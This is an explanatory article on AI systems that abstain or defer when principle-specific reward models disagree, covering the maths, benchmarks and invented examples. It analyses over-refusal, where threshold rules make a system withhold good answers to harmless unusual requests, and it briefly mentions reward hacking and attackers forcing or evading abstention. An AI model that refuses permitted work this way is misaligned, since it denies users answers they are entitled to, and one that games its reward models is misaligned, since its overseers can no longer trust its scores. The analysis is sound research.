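# Over-refusal and manipulation when AI systems abstain because their reward models disagree

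## How disagreement among reward models triggers abstention

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's answer a numerical score, meant to stand in for a human's judgment. AI companies use reward models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several draft answers. Some designs for cautious AI run several reward models, often one per moral principle, and compare their scores for each draft. The system answers unless the scores are too far apart, in which case it either abstains (gives no substantive answer) or defers (hands the case to a person).

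Abstaining when reward models disagree draws on two older fields of research. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied classifiers that may decline to classify, and moral philosophers have more recently asked how a person should act without knowing which moral theory is true. A rule that treats disagreement among scores as a sign of doubt also assumes that reward models diverge on bad or doubtful answers and converge on good ones. Related assumptions hold well enough in some tests to make the rule attractive, but unusual requests, deliberate attacks and the training process itself can each make it fail.

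### Reward models and their training

Most reward models learn from comparisons. People, or another AI system, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the reward model learns scores that would explain those choices. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, set out the standard version, which rests on a formula from the 1950s called the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the probability that a judge makes this choice is

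$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

where $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the model until the choices that the judges actually made come out as probable as possible. The finished model can then score answers that no person has read.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to a reward model's score for every answer to one prompt would not change any of its predicted choices. This matters a good deal when someone compares the raw scores of several models.

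Developers use the scores in two main ways. One is selection: a system drafts several answers, and the highest-scoring draft goes to the user or into a set of examples for further training. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, took the second route, fine-tuning language models on the best-scoring candidate for each prompt. The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the model that writes the answers, called the policy, changes step by step so as to earn higher scores. The usual objective is

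$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the policy $\pi$. The second subtracts a penalty for differing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model that training started with. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

Reward models make many mistakes, and a policy is rewarded as much for a mistaken high score as for a deserved one. RM-Bench tests whether reward models can detect small differences in content without being swayed by style. Xu and colleagues report that a leading reward model of the time picked the better answer in 46.6% of pairs on the benchmark's hard portion, where random guessing would score 50%. Such error rates are one reason to use several reward models instead of one.

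### One reward model per principle

Anyone who trains a reward model on moral judgements has to decide whose morality it should reflect, and philosophers disagree. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, cite a survey of philosophers in which 32% favoured consequentialism (judging acts by their results), 31% deontology (judging acts by rules and duties) and 37% virtue ethics (focusing on character). A designer who is unsure which view to choose can use a separate scorer for each.

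*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) turned this stance into algorithms. Each moral theory $i$ has a reward function $W_i$ and a credence $C_i$, the designer's degree of belief in the theory, and the credences sum to one. The obvious policy is to maximise the weighted sum $\sum_i C_i W_i$, but nobody knows how to put the theories on a common scale. Measuring one theory's reward in units a million times smaller than another's makes its numbers a million times larger, so it dominates the sum for no moral reason.

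Their remedies are voting schemes. In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget for voting for or against actions, and a sub-agent learns to use it to that theory's best advantage. In variance voting, the algorithm subtracts the mean from each theory's scores and divides by their standard deviation, then weights the results by credence and adds them. The two schemes choose differently in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for $X$ people, and the agent can do nothing, divert it onto a track where two people stand, or push a large man in front of it. The utilitarian reward function scores these options $-X$, $-2$ and $-1$, while the deontological one scores them $0$, $-1$ and $-4$. With $X=10$, equal credences and a single decision, variance voting gives about $-0.21$ to doing nothing, $0.49$ to diverting and $-0.27$ to pushing, so the agent diverts, which is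 each theory's second choice. In the experiments, Nash voting almost never chose this compromise and instead took the first choice of whichever theory had the higher credence.

Variance voting is also flawed, because adding an option that every theory ranks last can change the agent's choice. Ecoffet and Lehman added such a "doomsday" option to the classic two-option trolley dilemma. Its score of $-300$ stretched the utilitarian scale so far that the utilitarian preference among the remaining options shrank, and in many cases the agent switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that the weight of consequentialist theories should depend on the circumstances as well as on credences, because these theories fare badly when resources for deliberation are short.

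In all these experiments, disagreement between the theories changes what the agent does but never stops it from acting. A designer who wants the agent to abstain when the theories disagree must also assume that abstaining is an acceptable fallback whichever theory is right. This is often plausible for a chatbot, since a refusal rarely does serious harm, but the trolley problem shows that it can be wrong. Doing nothing there is the best option under deontology and the worst under utilitarianism, so an agent that did nothing whenever the two disagreed would side with deontology every time.

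Some evidence supports using separate moral scorers. Takeshita and colleagues fine-tuned a language model separately on three sets of human judgements, one for each family of moral theories, and combined the outputs with equal credences. On short descriptions of everyday conduct, the individual models agreed with common-sense verdicts in 71.5% to 77.1% of cases, and the combination agreed in 82.3%. Crowdworkers without special training in ethics supplied the judgements, so each model followed its theory only loosely.

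Developers working on systems closer to working chatbots tend to write rules rather than philosophical theories. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ENCORE, a safety reward model built around ten rules, such as respect for privacy and the prevention of discrimination. A large language model rated the answers in about 70,000 pairs from 0 to 1 on every rule. A smaller model with ten outputs, one per rule, then learned to reproduce the ratings. ENCORE's overall score is a weighted sum of these outputs. The weights depend on entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of values spreads over its possible range.

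ENCORE's entropy measures how scattered one rule's ratings are across the whole training set, not how much the ten rules' scores differ for one answer, so it does not measure disagreement. Li and colleagues found that rules with widely scattered ratings predicted human preferences poorly (a correlation of $-0.93$ on their combined data) and gave such rules less weight. This empirical finding may not hold elsewhere. A rule that rated every answer 0.8 would have zero entropy and receive the largest possible weight, even though it could not distinguish better answers from worse ones. Li and colleagues mention this case but consider it unlikely.

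On the safety portion of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, ENCORE ranked 88.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 85.5% with equal weights. It ranked 98.1% correctly on one set of prompts that a system should refuse, but only 72.4% on a companion set that a system should answer. An ordinary single-score model with the same architecture ranked 13.6% correctly on the companion set. Even a good multi-rule reward model therefore preferred the wrong response for more than a quarter of the prompts that should be answered, with no abstention threshold added.

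### The threshold rule

Call the set of reward models a panel, and let $s_1,\dots,s_K$ be the scores that its $K$ members give one answer, with mean $\bar{s}$. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the scores:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-\bar{s})^2}$$

The designer picks a threshold $\tau$. The system gives the answer if $d \le \tau$ and abstains if $d > \tau$.

In an invented example, a beekeeper asks how to destroy a diseased colony with as little suffering as possible. Answer A is accurate and humane. Four of the five reward models score it highly, but the harm-avoidance model gives it 0.2 because nearly every text about killing and poison in its training data had a low rating. Answer B is a refusal. Answer C is a courteous paragraph about the importance of bees and the value of professional advice. It contains nothing the beekeeper could use, but all five models overrate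 it.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Honesty | Fairness | Avoiding harm | Autonomy | Mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, unusual) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| B (refusal) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C (formulaic) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

A threshold of 0.2 blocks A and passes C. If A was the draft, the beekeeper gets B instead, which all but one of the panel's models score lower than A. Most of the disagreement on A comes from that one model, the model for avoiding harm, which contributes 0.25 of the 0.34 total in squared deviations. Without it, the disagreement on A would fall to 0.08.

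Three failures follow from this arithmetic. First, the rule over-refuses, withholding good answers to unusual but harmless requests. Second, attackers can manipulate it, either by raising disagreement so that legitimate users are refused (forced abstention) or by keeping disagreement low so that a bad answer gets through (evasion). Third, a policy in training can drift towards answers like C, on which the reward models agree because they share an error.

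The example also assumes that a score of 0.8 means the same thing for every reward model in the panel, which isn't guaranteed when the models learned from comparisons. Suppose that two reward models rank every pair of answers identically, but one scores all answers about cooking three points higher than the other does. The standard deviation of their scores is then 1.5 on every recipe, even though they predict the same choices. For this reason, Xu and colleagues regard uncertainty estimates for such scores as ill-defined, and they instead estimate uncertainty about the difference between two answers' scores. ENCORE avoids the problem by learning from direct ratings between 0 and 1.

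Principle-specific models have a further problem, because most principles have no bearing on most requests. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined the principles behind Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against written principles. In both datasets, each principle gave no preference between the two answers more than half the time. A privacy model must still score a bread recipe, and the panel's measured disagreement then depends on whether the model's neutral score is 0.5 or 1. That choice is a convention with no moral content.

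### Coverage and errors

An abstention threshold reduces errors by reducing the number of answers, so a fair assessment has to measure both. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, collects the usual measures. Coverage is the share of requests that the system answers. The error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong or that it should not have given. The over-refusal rate is the share of requests on which the system abstains, among those that human judges marked as fit to answer.

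In another invented example, 900 of 1,000 requests deserve an answer and 100 deserve a refusal. A system without a threshold answers them all. It gets 810 of the 900 right and 90 wrong, and it wrongly answers the other 100, so its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 19%. With a threshold, the system withholds 190 answers: 70 to requests that deserved refusal, 30 that were wrong and 90 that were right. Coverage falls to 81% and the error rate to 11%, since 90 of the remaining 810 answers are bad. Over-refusal rises from zero to 13%, because the system now withholds answers to 120 of the 900 requests that deserved one. A developer who published only the error rate would report the improvement but omit the rise in over-refusal.

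If the 190 abstentions had fallen at random, the error rate would have stayed near 19%. A threshold therefore lowers the error rate only to the extent that disagreement predicts error. Disagreement does predict error when language models answer questions and write summaries. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) added the disagreement across models to the uncertainty within a model and let systems abstain based on the total. On two datasets, this combined measure raised accuracy at 90% coverage by more than 1.5 points. However, those tasks have reference answers, which moral questions mostly lack, and the models that disagreed were writing answers rather than scoring them, as reward models do.

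In a study of an actual reward model, Xu and colleagues found that its rankings became less accurate on two benchmarks as its uncertainty rose. They estimated uncertainty from a single model by measuring how far a pair of answers lay from the training data, so the result supports abstaining under uncertainty in general more than it supports abstaining when several reward models disagree.

### Refusing, deferring and penalising

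Designers can put one and the same disagreement signal to three different uses, and the consequences of a false alarm differ for each.

Refusal at run time is the bluntest form of abstention. The system drafts an answer, computes the disagreement and withholds the draft if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a more flexible form, in which the model can stop at any point while it writes. Stopping earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1, which designers tune to set how often the model stops. The threshold rule doesn't compare an answer's mean reward with the reward for refusing. In the beekeeper's case, that comparison would have released A, because its mean of 0.70 is well above the 0.4 that the panel gives a refusal.

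A system that defers can pass a doubtful case to a human expert or a more powerful model, or collect more data (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). A false alarm then wastes time and money, but the beekeeper may still get an answer. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), the best rule is to defer when the system's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking, so high disagreement alone is not a good reason to defer. If the system's expected loss is 0.30, the expert's is 0.25 and the cost of asking is 0.10, the system should go ahead, however widely its scores vary. People help mainly when they know something the system does not. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) shows formally that a person with additional information can beat even the best possible predictor that lacks it.

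*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives the theoretical case for this kind of humility. It presents a mathematical model of a robot that can leave the decision about an action to a human. If the robot is uncertain about what the person wants, it has a reason to defer, provided that the person chooses well. If the person is sufficiently irrational, the robot does better to act at once or switch itself off.

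In practice, moral questions may lead to more referrals than a person can handle. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) gave language models dilemmas from Moral Machine, a public experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, and let them pass the decision to a human. The six models tested did so in 68% to 100% of cases. They did not use a panel of reward models, but a panel of moral principles would face similar dilemmas, and a threshold that sends nearly every case to a person automates very little. Xu and colleagues replaced the person with a stronger AI judge, which they consulted during training whenever the reward model's uncertainty crossed a threshold. This gave better results than consulting the judge at random the same number of times.

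The remaining use of disagreement never shows up as a refusal. In training, the developer subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the average score, so that the policy maximises $\bar{s} - \lambda d$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reason, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that maximising expected reward is not enough when the variance of the reward is large. A false alarm lowers the reward for an unusual but good answer, which makes the policy less likely to write one, and users cannot see that this has happened. In the beekeeper's case, the penalty widens C's lead over A.

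The signal for such a penalty can require little computation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models to measure the variance of their scores for the same answer. All ten shared one frozen language model as a base, so only their scoring heads, with 20,480 parameters in total, had to be trained. Because the models have nearly everything in common, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

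### Published systems

As of October 2026, no published system appears to combine principle-specific reward models with an abstention threshold, though each exists separately. ENCORE scores ten safety rules separately and then adds the scores. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, used 89 of them in their experiments, and trained on a weighted sum of the scores. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the trained models more helpful but also more harmful. A weighted sum makes that trade-off adjustable, but the policy can't tell from a middling total whether every criterion scored in the middle or some scored high and others low. Ecoffet and Lehman kept the ethical theories separate until their agent made a decision, but did not give it the option to abstain.

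Most systems that apply a threshold measure uncertainty with a single model or with an ensemble, which is a set of models that all estimate the same quantity. Most experiments on disagreement between reward models also use ensembles, so their results apply only partly to a panel whose models each score a different principle. When two members of an ensemble score an answer differently, at least one is wrong, but a model for honesty and a model for avoiding harm can score the same answer 0.9 and 0.2 and both be right.

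## What disagreement measures and what it misses

The reward models on a panel can score the same answer differently for several reasons. Their principles may conflict over it. Some models may score it unreliably because their training data contained little like it. The models may also use different scales, so the same judgment produces different scores. The threshold rule responds to the total spread, whatever the cause. It doesn't respond when every model makes the same mistake, because the scores then stay close together.

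### Conflict, ignorance and scale

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* defines conflict as a case where at least two principles favour different answers in a pair. In its example, "Take an aspirin" does better on helpfulness, while "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts. Two reward models that each applied one of these principles perfectly would still disagree here, and more training data would not bring their scores together. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses these results, adds that annotators disagreed even on pairs where the principles agreed. So some apparent conflict between principle-specific reward models may arise because the people who labelled the training data applied the principles differently.

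Many settings of a reward model's parameters fit the same training data about equally well. These settings give similar scores where the data are dense but can differ where the data are thin. A developer can therefore train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points and treat their disagreement as a sign that the data did not determine the answer. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) calls this kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning that more data could reduce it, and distinguishes it from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the data themselves. If half of all judges prefer one summary and half prefer the other, the models in a well-trained ensemble will agree on 50%, so their disagreement will be near zero.

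*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) calibrates each reward model to remove differences of scale, subtracting one constant from the model's scores and dividing by another, both set on separate data. This calibration doesn't remove offsets that depend on the prompt. For example, a reward model that overrates cooking answers and slightly underrates everything else can have a correct average and still disagree with the rest of the panel on every recipe.

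Given time, a developer can partly tell these causes apart. More training data should reduce disagreement caused by gaps in the training data, and recalibration should reduce disagreement caused by differences in scale, while real conflict remains after both. But a deployed system has to decide about one draft at a time, using only the spread.

### Accurate models that disagree

Suppose a woman wants help with a letter telling her brother why he is not invited to her wedding. The draft is clear and truthful, and it will hurt him. The panel's five reward models score it 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty, 0.8 for autonomy, 0.6 for fairness and 0.3 for avoiding harm. The mean is 0.7 and the disagreement is 0.23, so a threshold of 0.2 blocks the letter even though every score is correct.

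A designer might want the system to abstain in such cases anyway, out of respect for a question that people have not settled. That policy is defensible, but it would apply even to a panel that never erred, and it needs a measure of the stakes, which the spread doesn't provide. If all five models score a recipe for a poison gas at 0.1, the spread is zero and the threshold alone would let the recipe through. The designer has to add a minimum mean score to block it.

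### The shared part of the error

Averaging several scores removes some of their error, and Afrin and Shihab show that disagreement measures only the part that averaging can remove. For a single prompt, they write the calibrated score that reward model $j$ gives to answer $a$ as

$$r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the target quality, the score that answer $a$ deserves. Member $j$'s offset $b_j$ is the same for every answer to the prompt, while its error $e_j(a)$ changes from answer to answer and averages zero over the candidate answers. Suppose the panel has $J$ members, each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. If $\rho = 1$, all members make identical errors.

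A system that goes by the panel's mean score inherits the mean error $\bar{e}$. The variance of a mean is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by $J^2$. There are $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right)$$

Disagreement, written $D$ here, is the square of the standard deviation $d$ in the threshold rule. The target quality is the same in every score and disappears when the mean is subtracted. Offsets disappear too if they are equal, and otherwise add their own variance to $D$. With equal offsets, what remains is the average of the squared errors minus the square of the mean error, and its expected value is

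$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

The two quantities add up to $\sigma^2$, so for errors of a given size, whatever doesn't appear as disagreement stays in the mean score. With five members and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the total splits as follows.

| Correlation of errors ($\rho$) | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement ($D$) |
|---|---|---|
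| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The panel with a correlation of 0.2 is much safer than the one with 0.8, but it disagrees four times as much. A designer who chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore pick the worse one. If the errors are normally distributed and all pairs of members are equally correlated, a threshold of 0.6 on the standard deviation, applied to both panels, blocks about 69% of the safer panel's answers and about 6% of the other's.

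Designers mostly want to compare answers scored by the same panel. In the simplest version of the model, errors are normal, with the same variance and correlations on every answer, so the mean error is statistically independent of the disagreement. Abstaining when disagreement exceeds a threshold would then lower coverage and leave the typical error of the mean score unchanged. Disagreement becomes useful when the error variance $\sigma^2$ varies between answers. For example, every member's errors may grow on unfamiliar material, which raises both disagreement and the error of the mean. Disagreement misleads when the correlation $\rho$ varies, because an answer that triggers a weakness shared by the whole panel makes the mean less accurate and the scores more alike.

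The formula roughly fits real reward models. In a small test with two models, Afrin and Shihab estimated $\sigma^2$ at about 0.84 and $\rho$ at about 0.65. With those values the formula predicts a disagreement of 0.147, and they measured 0.176.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

It would help if some cleverer calculation could pick out the shared error from the panel's scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that none can, unless it brings in outside information or further assumptions. The proof is short:

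1. Take any function $h(a)$ that averages zero over the candidate answers.
2. Add $h(a)$ to the target quality and subtract it from every member's error. Each score becomes $(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h)$, which equals the old score exactly.
3. Any statistic of the scores therefore has the same value before and after the change. The shared error has changed by $h$, so the statistic cannot reveal it.

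Reward models can all make the same error without disagreeing. Suppose all five models score a polished draft 0.8 and a plain one 0.6. Those scores may be accurate, or all five models may overrate polish, and the polished draft may deserve 0.5 and the plain one 0.9. Disagreement is zero either way, but in the second case choosing the polished draft is a mistake.

Disagreement and error may still be related in practice, but a designer cannot establish the relation from the panel's scores alone and has to check it against something else, such as human verdicts. Assumptions can sometimes replace part of that check. Afrin and Shihab point to CARE, a method that treats scores as the result of hidden quality and shared influences. It can separate the two without using any correct answers, provided that its assumptions about their structure hold.

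### Panels without a common target

The derivation assumes that all members estimate the same quality, which is true of an ensemble but not of a panel with one model per principle. We could keep the formulas by letting $q$ stand for an overall verdict that combines the principles. The honesty model's "error" would then include every difference between the overall verdict and honesty, so the model could judge honesty perfectly and still have a large error. People also disagree about how to combine the principles, so they would disagree about the size of the errors.

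The alternative is to give each member its own target $q_j$, the score that the answer deserves under that member's principle. Subtracting the mean no longer removes quality. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, and the offsets are equal, expected disagreement becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \text{average spread of the true scores} + \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

The first term is zero for an ensemble, but it accounts for all of $D$ in the wedding letter example. A threshold on $D$ cannot separate the two terms, so lowering it to catch more errors also blocks more answers on which the principles merely conflict.

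The identification limit gets stronger under this reading. With a separate target for each principle, the function $h$ in the proof can differ from member to member, so the scores are not enough to identify even the errors that members don't share. A high score for honesty and a low score for avoiding harm could result from a real conflict between the two principles or from an error in either model.

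Someone who denies that moral answers have an overall quality can still accept that shared errors exist. If a courteous tone raises all five scores, each model has scored its own principle incorrectly, and we can recognize that error without deciding how the principles combine.

A panel's disagreement also doesn't measure concerns that its designers left out, so whether a draft passes can depend on who chose the principles. Suppose a farmer asks for the cheapest way to house 10,000 hens, and models for helpfulness, honesty, fairness, autonomy and harm to people all score the draft at 0.8. The disagreement is zero, but if the hens' welfare matters, the scores are too high. Adding an animal-welfare model that scores the draft at 0.2 raises the disagreement to 0.22, and a threshold of 0.2 now blocks the draft.

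Adding principles is only a partial answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* predicts that new principles will reduce the number of cases where no principle favors any option, but will also create more conflict. A designer who adds principles to fill gaps in a panel should therefore expect more abstentions at the same threshold.

### How well disagreement predicts error

How useful disagreement is in practice depends on how the errors of real reward models vary, which this mathematics does not settle. Gleave and Irving ran an early direct test with ensembles of reward models that compared summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with its own randomly initialised final layer. To measure error exactly, Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on the full set of human comparisons and generated the labels from its predictions, so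 they knew the true probability behind each label.

The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement accounts for roughly 13% of the variation in error. In another experiment, using disagreement to choose which 4,096 human comparisons a reward model should learn from worked no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's averaged predictions were still well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities roughly matched how often it was right, but disagreement among its members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong.

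Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one base model. They tested only one fairly narrow task, with models of at most about 1.3 billion parameters. Later work has been somewhat more encouraging. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) ranked predictions by several measures of uncertainty on three preference datasets. Keeping the predictions an ensemble was most certain about generally gave better results than a random selection, but the benefit was inconsistent across datasets and measures.

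*RewardUQ* (2026) compared the most common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose language models, and the paper's results suggest they would have done better to start from models already tuned to score answers. The comparison also penalises the confident errors that a threshold lets through, where the plausible ranges for two answers' scores don't overlap but the ranking is still wrong.

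### How many independent votes a panel holds

The formula for the mean error can be restated as a number of votes. A panel of $J$ members is as accurate as the average of

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent members with the same error variance. Five members with a correlation of 0.8 amount to 1.2 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.2 amount to 2.8. As the panel grows, the number approaches $1/\rho$ and never passes it.

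Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this measure to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority label. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, and a larger panel with the same correlation could be worth at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On pairs of answers from RewardBench, a task closer to what reward models do, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

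Mixing models from different companies helped less than one might hope. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

In Kohli's data, the judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items. The panel was right on 90.9% of those and 63.1% of the rest. Abstaining whenever any judge dissented would have cut the error rate from 28% to 9.1%, but it would also have cut coverage to 32% and withheld about 60% of the correct verdicts. Disagreement clearly helped identify errors here, but unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it looked, since nine independent judges of this quality would have been wrong on only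 about 0.02% of unanimous items.

Panels of judges with correlated errors can still be useful. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. But in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge, even though it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* than in Kohli's tests, with errors correlating at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Human panels provide more independent votes than either AI panel. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

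These judges chose between labels instead of giving scores, but actual reward models look no more independent. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were worth about 1.5 independent votes, measured against another reward model. Nobody appears to have published the same figure for a panel of principle-specific models. Scoring different principles could make their errors less alike, but developers often build such models from common parts. ENCORE's ten rule scores all derive from one language model's ratings, so a blind spot in that model could affect every score.

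### Reward models that are decisive where people are divided

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt that a panel's disagreement will flag the questions on which people disagree. They examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers, and found that preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the divergence came from causes other than carelessness. The most common was differing tastes in answer length, and others included ambiguous requests and disagreements over whether to refuse.

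Reward models are usually trained on the majority's choice, and models trained this way favoured one answer about as strongly when people were divided over a pair of answers as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small gap between the two answers' scores could identify the divided pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice didn't help. A language model acting as judge was no better. In the first dataset, it declared a winner in 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the pairs with strong agreement.

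Zhang and colleagues tested reward models one at a time, so a panel of them might still disagree on questions that divide people. But training on majority labels makes this less likely, because every member learns the same side of each dispute. Kohli found that disagreement among the panel of nine judges correlated only weakly with disagreement among the human annotators (rank correlation 0.30).

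Models can learn to predict when people will disagree if developers train them to. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and trained them on all the annotators' labels. These models scored between 0.58 and 0.65 at identifying pairs that divided annotators. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) takes a related approach, rewarding a language model during training when its stated confidence matches how much people agree. Both methods need each annotator's labels, which developers discard when they keep only the majority's choice.

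## Refusing harmless but unusual requests

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the system would have been right to answer. Most research on it concerns chatbots that learned in safety training to refuse dangerous requests and then refused safe ones too. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in Python. The request is harmless, but the words "how to kill a python" could also refer to killing a snake.

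An abstention threshold can also make a system refuse a harmless request that contains no alarming words, because the reward models disagree about the answer. Standard tests of over-refusal mostly measure the effect of alarming words, so a system could pass these tests and still refuse many unusual requests.

### Alarming words and divided scores

Lu and colleagues investigated why alarming words lead to refusals. They trained three open language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When training makes a model more likely to refuse a prompt $x$, its probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to the similarity of the two:

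$$\Delta P(\text{refusal} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

Here $K$ measures the similarity between two prompts' gradients, the directions in which they push the model's parameters during training. This similarity was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes throughout training, so refusal spread from the harmful prompts to the harmless ones.

None of this involves a panel. If all five reward models on a panel had learned to mark down the word "kill", they would agree about the Python answer. Alarming words trigger the disagreement rule only when some models mark them down and others don't, as with answer A in the beekeeper example. The wedding letter also exceeds the disagreement threshold, though it contains nothing alarming.

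A developer can partly separate these causes by rewording the request and the draft. If disagreement on answer A falls after "destroy" is changed to "euthanise" and "poison" to the name of a product, the wording caused it. If disagreement stays high, the cause is more likely the content, which may be unfamiliar to the reward models or involve conflicting principles.

### From unfamiliarity to refusal

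Reward models tend to make larger errors on unusual requests. When a system refuses any request on which its reward models disagree by more than a set threshold, a moderate increase in those errors causes a very large increase in refusals.

This example uses the five-member panel from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.2 between errors, equal offsets and no conflict between principles. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 0.2 affects answers of equal quality as follows.

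| Typical error of each reward model ($\sigma$) | Share of answers the threshold blocks |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.005% |
| 0.15 | 2.5% |
| 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 41% |

Errors that are two and a half times larger lead to about 8,000 times as many refusals. Many of these refusals are unnecessary. In the last row, the panel's mean score is typically off by only 0.15, so an answer that deserves 0.8 will nearly always have a mean above 0.4, the panel's score for a refusal in the beekeeper example. The threshold still blocks that answer in 41% of cases.

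The contrast would be smaller on a real panel if disagreement were only weakly correlated with error, as Gleave and Irving found with their reward models for summaries. Conflicts between principles, as in the wedding letter, cause additional refusals.

### How often principles conflict

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* offers some of the best data on how often principles conflict. It took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project to gather principles from the public, and applied them to two datasets in which people had compared pairs of answers. The language model GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured, if either. Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs.

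A system that abstained at every such conflict would answer at most 80% to 85% of similar requests. That figure is only a rough guide to the effect of a threshold, because the study compared two answers and counted any conflict, however slight, while a threshold applies to the spread of scores for one answer. Both datasets also focus on safety, and one is the part of Anthropic's preference data about avoiding harm, so conflicts are probably rarer among requests for recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

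When principles conflicted in the Anthropic data, the human labellers gave "be helpful" one of the lowest priorities, and reward models fine-tuned on their choices reproduced these priorities fairly closely. Giving helpfulness a low priority is reasonable in data about avoiding harm, but it could lead a reward model to give lower scores to helpful answers to any contested request, including harmless ones.

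### Flags when harm is rare

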